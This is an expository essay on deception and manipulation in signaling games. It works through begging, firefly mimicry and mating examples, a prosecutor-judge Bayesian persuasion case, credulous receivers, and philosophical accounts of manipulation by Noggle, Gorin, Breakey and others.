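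Bergstrom, Zollman and Huttegger (2013), in *Between cheap and costly signals*, propose partly honest communication as an alternative that does not require high costs. In the begging example, if the signal costs only 0.05, the population can reach a **hybrid equilibrium** in which all needy children and two in seven healthy ones beg. Of 1,000 children, 300 needy and 200 healthy ones beg. Parents feed one third of the children that beg and none of those that do not.

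Neither side can gain by changing its behavior. A healthy child that begs has a one-third chance of getting food worth 0.15, so its expected gain is 0.05, exactly what it loses by begging. When 60 percent of begging children are needy, feeding one is worth 0.5 × (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3) − 0.3 = 0 to the parent, so the parent is indifferent between feeding and refusing. The prosecutor who faced a moderate penalty for lying and the judge who sometimes believed him were in the same position.

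In a population, this can mean that some children always beg while others beg only when needy. If honest children become more common, responsive parents do better and spread, so healthy children benefit from begging. Dishonest begging then increases until responsive parents start to do worse. Kane and Zollman explain that populations with only these strategies cycle around the equilibrium, and that nearby populations containing other strategies move toward this cycle.

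The parent gains nothing from the information in this equilibrium, just as the judge gained nothing from the prosecutor's best policy. Feeding a begging child is no better for the parent than refusing it, so the parent would do equally well if it never fed any child. It is slightly worse off than if children never begged, because begging reduces its offspring's fitness and the parent shares in that loss.

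To compare full and partial honesty, Kane and Zollman generated 1,000 random versions of the game in which costly, fully honest signaling was possible, and tried 1,000 starting populations in each. In almost half of these games, very few starting populations evolved full honesty. Partial honesty was significantly more likely to evolve in a matching set of games with lower-cost signals, especially when the cost was low but not close to zero. Kane and Zollman then gave the children in the game both a low-cost and a high-cost signal, and concluded that partial honesty was far more likely to evolve than full honesty.

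The simulations drew costs and benefits evenly from a range of possible values, but those of real species may not be evenly distributed. Some field studies have found high signal costs, while others have failed to. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023) argue in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* that an honest animal's signal need not be very costly as long as a dishonest animal would face a worse trade-off.

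### Can every signal be deceptive?

Immanuel Kant argued that lying would be self-defeating if everyone lied whenever it was to their advantage. Skyrms claims that signaling games disprove this, because a population can settle into an equilibrium in which every signal deceives.

He illustrates the idea with a game that Fallis and Lewis retell as a story about mating. A species has three equally common types of female, and a male must choose where to mate after receiving a female's signal. In each cell, the first number is the female's payoff and the second is the male's.

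| Type of female | On land | In water | On the beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Suppose terrestrial and amphibious females send one signal and aquatic females send another. After the shared signal, the male thinks the female is equally likely to be terrestrial or amphibious. He expects a payoff of 8 on the beach but 5 on land or in water, so he chooses the beach. The terrestrial and amphibious females get 10, but would get 2 if he knew their type.

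The shared signal is deceptive by Skyrms's definition. When an amphibious female sends it, the signal raises the probability that she is terrestrial from one third to one half, and she gains at the male's expense. The aquatic female's signal is honest, so this game is not a case of universal deception. Fallis and Lewis say that Skyrms's argument against Kant uses a modified version in which every signal works like the shared one.

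Fallis (2015), in *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception*, replies that these signals leave the male less well informed than he could have been but do not mislead him. Godfrey-Smith similarly says that the female tells part of the truth, which is different from telling a half-truth. Fallis accepts that Skyrms's example counts as deception in Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan's broader sense, which includes keeping people from learning something.

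Fallis and Lewis defend this reply with the example of a shell game. A ball is under one of three cups, and you lift the third and find nothing. The probability that the ball is under the first cup rises from one third to one half. If the ball is under the second, Skyrms's definition implies that you have received misinformation, even though you have only learned that the third cup is empty, which is true.

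The definition also gives odd results for sequences of evidence. Suppose the first of three states is true, and one piece of evidence moves the probabilities from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5). A second moves them to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). Each step counts as misinformation because it raises the probability of a false state. But together the steps raise the probability of the true state and lower that of both false ones.

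### Rival definitions

Fallis and Lewis keep Skyrms's basic idea but measure its two parts differently. They propose that a signal is misleading only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall. To be deceptive, it must also benefit the sender in a way that explains why they send it. The receiver need not suffer, so a white lie told to spare someone embarrassment can still be deceptive.

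In the mating game, terrestrial and amphibious females might each have their own signal but send the other type's signal 2/9 of the time. When an amphibious female sends the terrestrial signal, the male assigns a probability of 7/9 to her being terrestrial and 2/9 to her being amphibious. This is less accurate than his prior of one third for each type, so Fallis and Lewis count the signal as deceptive. But the male chooses the beach after either signal, so the amphibious female gains nothing by sending the wrong one. Fallis and Lewis answer that she does better with her strategy as a whole than by always revealing her type, and that many equilibria of this game contain misleading signals. Their answer is a better explanation of why vagueness persists than of why any particular false signal does.

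Their case against Skyrms's measure of benefit is stronger. They describe a different game in which one misleading signal earns the sender 4, compared with 0 if the receiver knew the truth. Skyrms would count that difference as a benefit to the sender. But the signal earns less than her average payoff in that state, which is 4.5, and less than the 12 she would have earned from an uninformative signal. Selection would therefore make the misleading signal rarer despite this benefit.

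Godfrey-Smith calls a use of a signal deceptive if it would undermine the signaling system by becoming more common, and distinguishes such uses from those that help keep the system going. False firefly flashes are deceptive in this sense, because males would stop responding if more than one in five flashes were false. The prosecutor's false "guilty" reports are too, since even a few more would make the judge acquit. Terrestrial and amphibious females who share a signal do not undermine the system, so Godfrey-Smith does not count them as deceivers.

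Fallis and Lewis reply that this test can err in both directions. In the equilibrium with the 2/9 error rate, amphibious females could always send the terrestrial signal and males would still choose the beach. If these females instead used their own signal more than 8/9 of the time, males would start taking them to the water, so the accurate signal would undermine the arrangement.

Gregory McWhirter defines deception by comparing one sender with the rest of the population. Receivers respond to a signal according to its average use. A sender misuses the signal if she sends it under different conditions and this makes receivers underestimate the probability of the true state and overestimate that of a false one. She deceives them if she also benefits. The definition covers someone who insincerely says "I love you" in a population where most people mean it.

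The objection is that misuse disappears once everyone does it. If all prosecutors adopt the same policy, none of them misuses "guilty", however many innocent people the judge convicts. McWhirter's definition can also classify helpful signals as deceptive. In one of Fallis and Lewis's examples, a sender uses a signal more precisely than others do. The receiver doesn't know this, so he assigns the true state a lower probability than he would if he knew how she uses the signal, but he is still better informed than before.

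### The mimic that everyone expects

Accuracy-based definitions of deception are hard to apply to firefly mimicry, the standard example of deception in animals. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* describes the problem that arises once the prey adapt to the mimic.

Suppose a patch of forest contains a mate with probability 0.45, a predator with probability 0.05 and neither with probability 0.5. Mates and predators both flash. At first, males respond as if every flash came from a mate, so a predator's flash reduces the probability they assign to a predator from 0.05 to zero. Once selection has adjusted their responses to the mimics, males respond as if a flash came from a mate with probability 0.9 and a predator with probability 0.1. The predator's flash now raises the probability they assign to a predator from 0.05 to 0.1, so it no longer seems to mislead them, even though she still eats some of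 the males that approach.

Fallis and Lewis at first accepted this conclusion. In their 2017 paper, they call the mimic sneaky but say that she stops being deceptive once the population reaches equilibrium. In another of their examples, this has the strange result that wider copying ends the deception. Amphibious females gradually start to copy the signal of terrestrial females. When two in seven of them copy it, a male who gets the signal from an amphibious female thinks there is only a 2/9 chance that she is amphibious, down from one third, so the signal misleads him. When all of them copy it, that chance is one half, and the signal correctly indicates that a female is one type or the other.

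Their conclusion also depends on how we measure accuracy, a question they leave open. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability of the true state, so the predator's flash counts as an improvement. The Brier score adds up the squared errors for all the states. When a predator is present, the flash raises this total from 1.36 to 1.62 because the male becomes much more confident that he has found a mate, so by this measure the flash still misleads him. Fallis and Lewis have argued elsewhere against the Brier rule, and hold that ruling out a false possibility is always progress.

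A reader's reply to *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* shows why looking only at the probability of the true state can go wrong. Someone is searching for an object that is equally likely to be in the north, south, east or west. Two thirds of witnesses tell the truth, and the rest point in the opposite direction. The object is in the north, and a hostile witness says it is in the south. The searcher's probability for north rises from 1/4 to 1/3, but her probability for south rises to 2/3, so she walks directly away from the object. The logarithmic rule would imply that the witness had helped her, because her probability for north rose.

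Sobel's baseline avoids the puzzle if the predator has another signal that males would recognize. Maquitico and colleagues observed that *Photuris* females glow differently when they respond to males of their own species. If a *Photinus* male could recognize that glow, it would reveal the predator to him, and the mimicked flash would be deceptive by comparison, no matter how well he had adapted.

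Another solution gives the flash a meaning that can be false. The essay credits Skyrms and Jeffrey Barrett with the idea that a signal's meaning comes from the situations where the sender and receiver share an interest. Male fireflies and females of their own species both benefit from finding each other, so the flash means that a mate is present and is false when a predator sends it. In the court case, the prosecutor and judge both want a conviction when the defendant is guilty. On this account, "guilty" would mean that the defendant is guilty, even if the prosecutor insisted that it described only the test.

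Fallis and Lewis (2021) also changed their position in *Animal deception and the content of signals*. They now say that mimicry misleads the receiver, and they offer their own account of signal content to explain how.

The table applies the main definitions to three of the cases. It assumes that all terrestrial and amphibious females share one signal, that males have adapted to the mimic, and that all prosecutors follow the same policy.

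| Definition of deception | Vague mating signal | Mimicked flash | "Guilty" report about an innocent defendant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skyrms: misinformation that benefits the sender at the receiver's expense | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fallis and Lewis, 2017: loss of accuracy that benefits the sender | No | No | Yes |
| Godfrey-Smith: a use that would undermine the system if more common | No | Yes | Yes |
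| McWhirter: departure from the population's average use that benefits the sender | No | Yes | No |

### Deception between partners

Martínez thinks it is a mistake to look for manipulation in individual signals. He treats the sender and receiver as partners who build a channel that turns states into acts. What matters to each is how well the whole channel serves its interests.

In the mating game, the female's best arrangement gives her an average payoff of 10 and the male about 8.7. The male's best arrangement gives her about 4.7 and him 10. Martínez considers a compromise halfway between them, which gives her about 7.3 and him about 9.3. Under this compromise, terrestrial females mate on land 30 percent of the time and otherwise on the beach. Amphibious females mate in water 70 percent of the time and otherwise on the beach. Aquatic females always mate in water.

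One way to achieve this is to have a separate signal for each place. Terrestrial females send the "beach" signal 70 percent of the time, and amphibious females send it 30 percent of the time. When an amphibious female sends it, the male's probability that she is amphibious falls from 0.33 to 0.3. She gets a payoff of 10 instead of the 2 she would have got if he had known her type, and he gets 8 instead of 10. The signal is therefore deceptive by Skyrms's definition, even though two fully cooperative partners might have designed this arrangement. Martínez shows that it is also misleading by the accuracy measures Fallis and Lewis discuss.

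The result in Martínez's example depends on partners who want somewhat different things and agree to compromise. A shortage of signals alone would not produce it. If partners with identical payoffs had only two signals for three states, some signals would raise the probability of a false state and so carry misinformation, but they would not be deceptive, because the sender could never gain from the receiver's ignorance.

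The same compromise is possible without misleading signals. Each female could reveal her type, and the male could then choose the beach for 70 percent of terrestrial females and 30 percent of amphibious ones. Every payoff would be the same on average. The arrangement is therefore deceptive if the female randomizes but not if the male does, which supports Martínez's view that calling it deceptive reveals little about how fairly they treat each other. The label does reflect a difference in what the male knows, since he learns the female's type only in the version where he randomizes.

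Martínez adds that receivers can manipulate too, by refusing to do what the sender wants. In the equilibrium that is best for the male, he never chooses the beach, and terrestrial and amphibious females have to accept a payoff of 2. Martínez argues that if the female manipulates the male in her best equilibrium, then he also manipulates her in his.

*Comment on “Deception as Cooperation”* accepts that senders and receivers build their codes together but argues that it is still useful to ask what a code is for. Some codes help receivers make decisions, while others mainly help senders control them.

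The halfway compromise is also unstable. Martínez notes that the two extreme arrangements are equilibria but no compromise between them is. If the male chooses the beach whenever he gets the "beach" signal, every terrestrial and amphibious female does better by always sending it. To keep the compromise, partners would need some way to hold each other to it.

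## Receivers who misread the sender

The guarantee that a rational judge cannot lose on average by listening to the prosecutor depends on her knowing his policy, reasoning by Bayes's rule and starting from the right prior. The models usually meet the last condition by having her share the prosecutor's prior. Any of these assumptions can fail while the others hold.

Suppose the judge is credulous and believes every report of "guilty". Under the policy that works best against a rational judge, the prosecutor reports "guilty" for 600 of 1,000 defendants. The credulous judge is certain that all 600 are guilty, although half are innocent. She still reaches the same verdicts as a rational judge, 700 of them correct, so her only error at this stage is overconfidence.

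But a prosecutor who knows that the judge is credulous won't keep to this policy. She would never doubt him, however many false reports he made, so he can call everyone guilty. She then convicts all 1,000 defendants, of whom 300 are guilty, and her accuracy falls to 30 percent, below the 70 percent she would have had with no message. He doesn't need the power to commit, and she can't protect herself by demanding stronger proof, because she is certain of guilt after every report.

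If only some judges are credulous, the rational ones may protect them. Suppose the prosecutor must commit to one policy for all judges and can say only "guilty" or "innocent". His original policy wins convictions in 60 percent of cases before either kind of judge. If he instead calls every defendant guilty, only the credulous judges convict, and they convict everyone. He therefore changes his policy only if more than 60 percent of judges are credulous.

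### Exaggeration when some receivers are credulous

In ordinary cheap talk, receivers subtract whatever exaggeration they expect, so the sender has no natural place to stop. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, show that credulous receivers can provide a stopping point. In one of their examples, a sender such as a financial analyst addresses a market in which a share α of investors believe him literally. The others know his strategy. He wants the average response to exceed the true value x by b, and in equilibrium he reports:

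m(x) = x + b/α

Suppose a stock is worth 50, the analyst wants the average response to be 55, and a quarter of investors are credulous. He reports 70. The credulous investors act on 70, while the others subtract 20 and act on 50, so the average is 55. A higher report would push the average above 55.

The credulous investors may do worse than if they had heard nothing. Their squared error is always 400. If stock values have a standard deviation of 10, an investor who ignored the analyst and always acted on the average value would have a mean squared error of only 100.

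The analyst exaggerates more when credulous investors are rarer, because fewer people have to move the average by the same amount. If credulous investors made up a tenth of the market, the analyst would report 100. The other investors learn the true value exactly, which they could not do if everyone were rational. This result requires a scale with no upper limit, so that senders can always exaggerate further.

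Kartik and colleagues use the model to explain why regulators might require banks to separate research from investment banking. If all investors were rational, the analysts' bias would only make their reports less informative, so the bank would benefit from removing the conflict of interest on its own. But it may prefer to keep the conflict if it can exploit credulous investors. A mandatory separation would protect those investors without affecting investors who can decode the reports.

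Chen (2011), in *Perturbed communication games with honest senders and naive receivers*, also allows for senders who always tell the truth. A rational receiver may then respond less strongly to a bolder claim. For example, suppose that only honest sellers call their product "good", and that its quality is 70. "Excellent" is true of products with a quality of 90, but four in five sellers who say it are exaggerating, and their products average 60. A rational buyer therefore estimates the quality of an "excellent" product at 66, lower than the 70 for a "good" one. Sellers can still gain by exaggerating if a quarter of buyers believe the claim outright, because the average estimate for an "excellent" product is then 72.

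### Knowing only how people behave on average

A receiver can also be deceived when she has accurate information about how senders behave on average. Ettinger and Jehiel (2005), in *Towards a Theory of Deception*, illustrate this with the belief that liars avoid eye contact. In their example, honest people slightly enjoy eye contact and manipulative people slightly dislike it, so manipulators make eye contact only when they have something to gain.

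Suppose 30 percent of people are honest, and the receiver has to decide whether to trust someone in 20 percent of encounters. Across all encounters, honest people always make eye contact and manipulators do so a fifth of the time. The probability that someone who makes eye contact is honest is therefore:

0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.68

If the receiver trusts anyone she thinks is more likely than not to be honest, she trusts everyone who looks her in the eye. When trust is at stake, everyone looks her in the eye, but only 30 percent are honest. She is therefore right in 30 percent of these encounters, and would be right in 70 percent if she trusted nobody. The manipulators' tactic works as long as these encounters make up no more than 3/7 of the total.

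Psychologists call the underlying mistake the **fundamental attribution error**, the tendency to explain behavior by a person's character and overlook the situation. Ettinger and Jehiel find the same mistake in the Grimms' tale of the wolf and the seven young kids. The kids tell the wolf they would recognize their mother by her soft voice and white feet, yet they still trust these signs when he comes back with both.

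Jehiel (2026) generalizes the idea in *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts*. Players group situations together, know only the average behavior within each group, and respond as if people behaved that way in every situation in the group. In one application, an employer watches a new employee during a probation period and then decides whether to monitor him. All employees prefer to slack off when unmonitored. Impatient employees care only about the present, while patient ones plan ahead. The employer knows how often each type works overall, but not how monitoring affects them.

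Suppose probation lasts 10 weeks and the job lasts another 90, patient and impatient employees are equally common, and monitoring costs a fifth of a full week's output. Impatient employees slack off during probation, so the employer monitors them and they work for the remaining 90 weeks, or 90 percent of the time overall. Patient employees work for five weeks of probation, just enough to avoid monitoring, and then do nothing, so they work only 5 percent of the time.

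After seeing an employee work for five weeks, an employer concludes that he is almost certainly the impatient type, which her statistics show to be hardworking. She expects him to work about 87 percent of the time without monitoring, so she leaves him alone and gets nothing. Her statistics are correct, but they don't show that the impatient employees worked because she monitored them.

*An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2021) tested the theory in the laboratory and found behavior consistent with three quarters of subjects reasoning in this coarse way.

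### Offering an interpretation of known facts

A sender can also persuade without providing new information. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) studies senders who interpret facts that the receiver already has. In its main example, an entrepreneur's first two startups failed and the next three succeeded. An investor wants to predict whether the sixth will succeed. She initially considers every success rate between 0 and 1 equally likely.

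In this example, the same success rate applies to all five startups, and if she assumes so, she estimates a 57 percent chance that the next one will succeed. The entrepreneur tells her that he has changed and that only the last three count, which raises her estimate to 80 percent. His story also fits the facts better, since the record has a probability of 8.3 percent under his story and 1.7 percent under the true interpretation.

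Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that the receiver adopts whichever interpretation she has heard that makes the known facts most probable. She uses Bayes's rule once she has an interpretation, but not when choosing one. A fully Bayesian receiver would also consider how plausible each interpretation was before she saw the facts, and would take into account that the sender chose his after seeing them.

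The need to fit the facts limits what the sender can achieve. In the court case, suppose that half of all defendants look nervous, whether or not they are guilty, so nervousness is not evidence of guilt. Under any interpretation of nervousness, Bayes's rule gives:

P(guilty | nervous) × P(nervous) = 0.3 × P(nervous | guilty) ≤ 0.3

Under the true interpretation, nervousness has a probability of 0.5. An interpretation that fits at least as well can raise the judge's posterior probability of guilt to at most 0.6, which is enough for the prosecutor to win a conviction. He says that guilty defendants always look nervous, while only 3/7 of innocent ones do. Under his interpretation, nervousness has a probability of 0.6, so the judge prefers it to the true one. Her posterior is then 0.5, and she convicts.

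If the defendant is calm, the prosecutor can say that the guilty are always calm and that only 3/7 of innocent people are. The judge convicts again, so she convicts everyone and is right 30 percent of the time, like the credulous judge. Her posterior is 0.5 whatever she sees, which would be impossible for a rational judge with a prior of 0.3. A judge who remembered both explanations could notice that they contradict each other. In *Tailored Stories*, Aina derives limits on how far a sender who supplies interpretations can manipulate beliefs across different signals.

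A rival can counter the prosecutor without telling the truth. If the defense lawyer says that everyone looks nervous in court, his interpretation gives nervousness a probability of 1, which is higher than under either of the other interpretations. The judge therefore adopts it, stays at her prior of 0.3, and acquits. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find more generally that competition favors interpretations that make the facts unsurprising, which keeps receivers close to their priors even when the facts should have changed their minds.

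This kind of persuasion can also help a receiver whose own interpretation was poor. In their *Online Appendix*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam divide its effect into two parts: the value of replacing the receiver's own interpretation with the true one, and the effect of replacing the true interpretation with the sender's. The judge and the investor started with the true interpretation, so they could not gain from the first part.

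### Why the guarantee fails

In each of these cases, the receiver is wrong about how the messages or facts she sees come about. Let π(m | ω) be the actual probability of message m in state ω, and let ã(m) be the action that would be best if the policy were the one she believes in. Her average payoff is:

Σ μ₀(ω) × π(m | ω) × u(ã(m), ω)

The sum runs over all states and messages. If the receiver is right about the sender's policy, the sum is at least as high as her payoff with no message. If she is wrong, it can be lower, because she chooses her responses for frequencies that differ from the actual ones.

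Being wrong about the prosecutor's policy doesn't always hurt the judge. The credulous judge was no worse off until the prosecutor changed his policy to exploit her. An overly suspicious judge is also wrong about the policy, but if she ignores an honest prosecutor and acquits everyone, she is still right 70 percent of the time, as she would have been without him. She could have been right every time by trusting him.

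### Different priors

A receiver whose prior differs from the sender's can understand the sender's policy perfectly and still lose on average, so differing priors do not fit this pattern. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*, Alonso and Câmara (2016) study a sender and receiver who openly disagree about how likely each state is but agree on how likely each message is in each state.

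In their example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a new project. Her effort equals her estimate of the project's value, which may be 1, 1.5 or 2. The politician gives these values probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, while the bureaucrat gives them 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50. Her estimate is therefore 1.7, and his is 1.1. He expects that revealing the true value would lower her effort to 1.1 on average, which seems to be a reason to leave her optimism alone.

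He can do better with a pilot study that reveals only whether the value is 1.5. If it is, her estimate falls to 1.5. If it isn't, her estimate rises to about 1.83, because she still thinks 2 is much more likely than 1. She gives a rise a probability of 0.6, so she expects no change on average. He gives it a probability of 0.9, so he expects her average effort to rise to 1.8. Alonso and Câmara prove that when there are at least three possible values, a politician in this position can gain from some study for almost every pair of priors.

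Whether the study hurts the bureaucrat depends on whose prior is right, and Alonso and Câmara take no position on that. The study reduces the mean squared error of her estimate from 0.11 to 0.08 if her prior is right, but increases it from 0.43 to 0.59 if his is.

Suppose a judge thinks that 30 percent of defendants are guilty, but the prosecutor knows that only 10 percent are. He openly commits to a policy of reporting "guilty" for every guilty defendant and 3/7 of innocent ones, and the judge convicts after every such report. She convicts about 49 percent of defendants and is right 61 percent of the time, but she would have been right 90 percent of the time by acquitting everyone. She already understands the policy, so to correct her mistake she needs to know how many defendants are actually guilty.

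## Does persuasion with commitment count as manipulation?

Even if the judge makes none of these mistakes, she still convicts innocent people, because the prosecutor designed his investigation to have that effect. But he hides nothing about his method, which is a reason to doubt that he manipulates her.

Philosophers have no agreed definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three groups, which treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Pressure means tactics such as nagging and emotional blackmail, which make it unpleasant to refuse. The prosecutor doesn't pressure the judge, since she faces no penalty for acquitting. If he manipulates her, he does so through what he lets her learn.

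### The case that it is not manipulation

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't conscious of and couldn't easily become aware of. The judge knows the policy, so she is fully conscious of its influence and can calculate its effect on her beliefs.

However, the prosecutor's openness alone does not show that he isn't manipulating the judge. In *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, Cohen (2023) describes a mother who makes her daughter feel guilty about a trivial decision that is none of the mother's business. The daughter sees what her mother is doing but gives in anyway, even though she thinks the guilt is unwarranted. The judge, by contrast, convicts only because the evidence meets her own standard, and she would stop convicting if the prosecutor made his policy any looser.

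The judge's beliefs are also right on average, because half the defendants with a "guilty" report are guilty. The other half are innocent, but errors alone don't show manipulation. The forensic test described earlier returned a match for 140 innocent defendants, and nobody would accuse the laboratory of manipulation. However, the laboratory would remove its errors if it could, while the prosecutor chose his error rate because it wins the most convictions. So although he doesn't systematically fool the judge, he may still be using her.

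The judge is also no worse off than if she had heard nothing, but this is weak evidence against manipulation, because few philosophers think manipulation has to harm its target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that showing a nudge benefits people does not settle whether it manipulates them.

The comparison with silence is also open to dispute, because whether the prosecutor owes the judge a conclusive investigation depends on his role. Cohen quotes Thomas Carson's view that withholding information can be deception if there is a clear expectation, promise or professional obligation to provide it. A prosecutor plausibly owes a court more than a car dealer owes a customer, even if the payoffs in the two cases are identical.

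Finally, the prosecutor relies on the judge's reasoning. In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) argues that manipulators can also rely on their target's reasoning. In one of his examples, someone plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months and spends the time winning your trust with sensible advice and sound arguments. He then has to leave the country and never tells the lie. Gorin thinks this person was manipulating you all along, though everything he told you was true and useful.

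In that example, however, you would have to read the man's journal to discover his purpose, whereas the judge already knows that the prosecutor wants a conviction whatever the facts are. Gorin's example shows that good arguments can serve a manipulator whose aims are hidden, but not that such arguments are still manipulative when the listener knows both the aims and the method.

### The case that it is manipulation

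The prosecutor is responsible for the judge's uncertainty. In the model, he could have chosen a conclusive investigation just as easily, and the judge would have preferred it. He didn't choose it because it would have led to only half as many convictions.

One reply is that everyone who communicates leaves something out. Suppose that 30 percent of a school's students are strong, and the school openly gives an A to the top 60 percent. Employers hire anyone who has at least a 50 percent chance of being strong, so they hire everyone with an A. The probabilities match those of the court case, but "manipulation" seems too harsh a word for a coarse grading scale. Coarse grades take little work to produce and avoid distinctions that exams measure badly.

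This defense weakens if the school chose to give As to 60 percent of students because employers would tolerate no more. Suppose employers raised their standard to 0.75. A school that used coarse grades for convenience would keep its scale, but one that had designed the scale around employers' beliefs would cut the share of As to 40 percent, the largest share that meets the new standard. Employers who know only the current rule cannot tell which kind of school they face.

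The prosecutor also takes all the gain, since the judge does no better than she would by acquitting everyone. An unequal division of the gain may be unfair, but it doesn't make the influence manipulative. A monopolist who charges a buyer exactly what a product is worth to her also takes all the gain from the sale, without manipulating her. Suppose the prosecutor gave false "guilty" reports about only one in seven innocent defendants. The judge would then be right in 900 of 1,000 cases instead of 700. He would still be limiting what she learns for his own purposes, so anyone who objects to that should object to the milder policy too.

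A third argument is that some of the reports move the judge away from the truth, and that those about innocent defendants are deceptive in Sobel's sense. Showing that they are also manipulative takes a further step, because Cohen argues that deception and manipulation only partly overlap. In one of his cases, a grumpy man who knows the way to the market tells a passerby that he doesn't, to avoid a conversation. Cohen thinks the man deceives the passerby without manipulating him, because the man gives no thought to how the passerby's mind works and isn't trying to use him in any plan.

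Unlike the grumpy man, the prosecutor works out how much evidence the judge requires, and his plan depends on her verdict. But she knowingly accepts the risk of error. A shopkeeper who mixes faulty bulbs into every box and prints the number on the label hasn't tricked his customers. We might judge him differently if he knew which bulbs were faulty and picked one out for a particular customer. Likewise, the accusation of manipulation is more serious if the prosecutor knows that a defendant is innocent when he reports "guilty" than if he knows only the test result.

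### Knowing the policy and consenting to it

The remaining argument is that the judge knows the policy but never agreed to it. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, examines both knowledge and consent in his account of **rational manipulation**, which is persuasion by sound arguments that leaves out inconvenient evidence. It has five conditions, each of them necessary:

1. The persuader aims to convince the listener of a claim.
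2. He believes that the claim is true and rationally justified.
3. He knows of true information that the listener might take as important evidence against it.
4. He deliberately leaves this information out, for fear that it would mislead her.
5. She has no compelling reason to expect him to leave it out.

Suppose a prosecutor sincerely believes that a defendant is guilty. He knows that a witness placed the defendant elsewhere, but he doesn't mention the statement because he thinks the witness is confused. The first four conditions hold, so whether he manipulates the judge depends on what she has reason to expect. If the law requires prosecutors to disclose such statements, she has no reason to expect the omission, and he manipulates her. If the court has announced that prosecutors will leave out witnesses they consider unreliable, the fifth condition fails. Breakey gives the similar example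 of jurors who know that the rules keep some evidence about a defendant's past misconduct from them.

The fifth condition also fails for the prosecutor who commits to a public policy. The judge knows that he will not tell her everything, and she knows how often his reports will be wrong. Other conditions may fail as well. If he knows that a defendant is innocent, he doesn't believe his own claim, and the objection is the cruder one that he is misleading her. If he designed the investigation so that he would never find the contrary evidence, he has nothing to leave out. Breakey warns that conduct that fails one of his conditions may still be wrong.

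Breakey also proposes a "sunlight test". Rational manipulation fails it because the tactic would not work if the listener understood it and had to consent. The prosecutor's policy, by contrast, works only if the judge understands it, although nobody asks for her consent. If she thought he could say anything he liked, she would acquit everyone, as she did under cheap talk.

Breakey says expecting an omission helps a listener because she can then decide whether to engage with the persuader and can look for information elsewhere. A car buyer who dislikes one dealer's test drive can visit another dealer or hire a mechanic. A judge has neither option if she must rule on every case and hears from only one prosecutor.

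She would lose nothing by ignoring his reports, but this gives her little bargaining power. If she could commit to convicting only at a posterior of 0.9, he would have to make far fewer false reports, and she would be right about 97 percent of the time. Without that commitment, she would be tempted to convict whenever a report left her posterior at 0.6, and he knows it. Her complaint is therefore partly about power, because only he can commit. This is a reason to give her other sources of evidence, whether or not we call his conduct manipulation.

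A policy can be public but unread. Breakey says that mentioning evidence only in the fine print in order to suppress it is still rational manipulation. The same reasoning applies to a policy that a sender publishes where he expects nobody to look. On Susser and colleagues' definition, the influence is hidden only if the receiver could not easily have found and understood the policy.

Publication also stops protecting receivers if too few of them read the policy. If enough judges believe every report without reading the policy, the prosecutor does best by calling every defendant guilty, as he did with credulous judges, even though this policy is public.

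### How the philosophical accounts apply

Gorin argues against the view that manipulation always bypasses or subverts the target's rational capacities. These include her ability to revise beliefs logically, weigh options against her values and act on her conclusions. The prosecutor doesn't bypass these capacities, because his reports would have no effect without them.

Whether the prosecutor subverts the judge's reasoning depends on what that reasoning is for, and Gorin distinguishes a narrow reading from a wide one. On the narrow reading, its function is to help her achieve her ends given her beliefs and values, and it does. On the wide reading, its function is to guide her toward whatever the facts support, including facts she doesn't know. Without a report, she would acquit every defendant. A false "guilty" report therefore impedes her reasoning by leading her to convict an innocent defendant,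 but a true report helps her convict a guilty defendant. Each occurs 300 times in 1,000 cases, so on the wide reading the policy subverts her reasoning as often as it helps.

Robert Noggle's account is a leading version of the trickery view. He wrote in 1996 that manipulative action is the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A false belief falls short, as does an emotion that doesn't suit the situation. For Noggle, whether an act is manipulative depends on whether the influencer himself regards the result as faulty.

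If the prosecutor sees only the test result, he gives the judge the same belief he holds, so he doesn't trick her. But if he knows the defendant is innocent, he is trying to make her think guilt is much more likely than he does, and on Noggle's account he manipulates her. Her estimate may be reasonable given his policy, but he knows it is far from the truth.

Gorin later defined manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons", a definition the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. The prosecutor's reports track guilt only as closely as he needs them to. He could have made them match the facts in every case, but he chose a policy under which 300 of them don't. He probably looks more manipulative on this account than on any of the others.

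The encyclopedia points out a difficulty for all such accounts: "reasons" can mean several things. If the judge's reasons are the facts about guilt, the prosecutor deliberately lets his reports depart from them, but if they are whatever her evidence supports, she responds to them correctly every time. *Interpersonal Manipulation* focuses instead on the manipulator, whom it describes as negligent about whether his influence reveals reasons to the target. A committed prosecutor can't succeed if he is negligent in this way, because a rational judge would ignore uninformative reports. He therefore cares about giving her reasons, but only because they get him convictions.

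A benevolent sender with the same policy helps to test whether the sender's selfishness is the real problem. A doctor thinks that exercise would benefit all her patients. Thirty percent of them have a heart condition, and they will start exercising only if they think their own chance of having it is at least 50 percent. She openly uses a screening test that flags everyone with the condition and three in seven of the others, and 60 percent of her patients start exercising.

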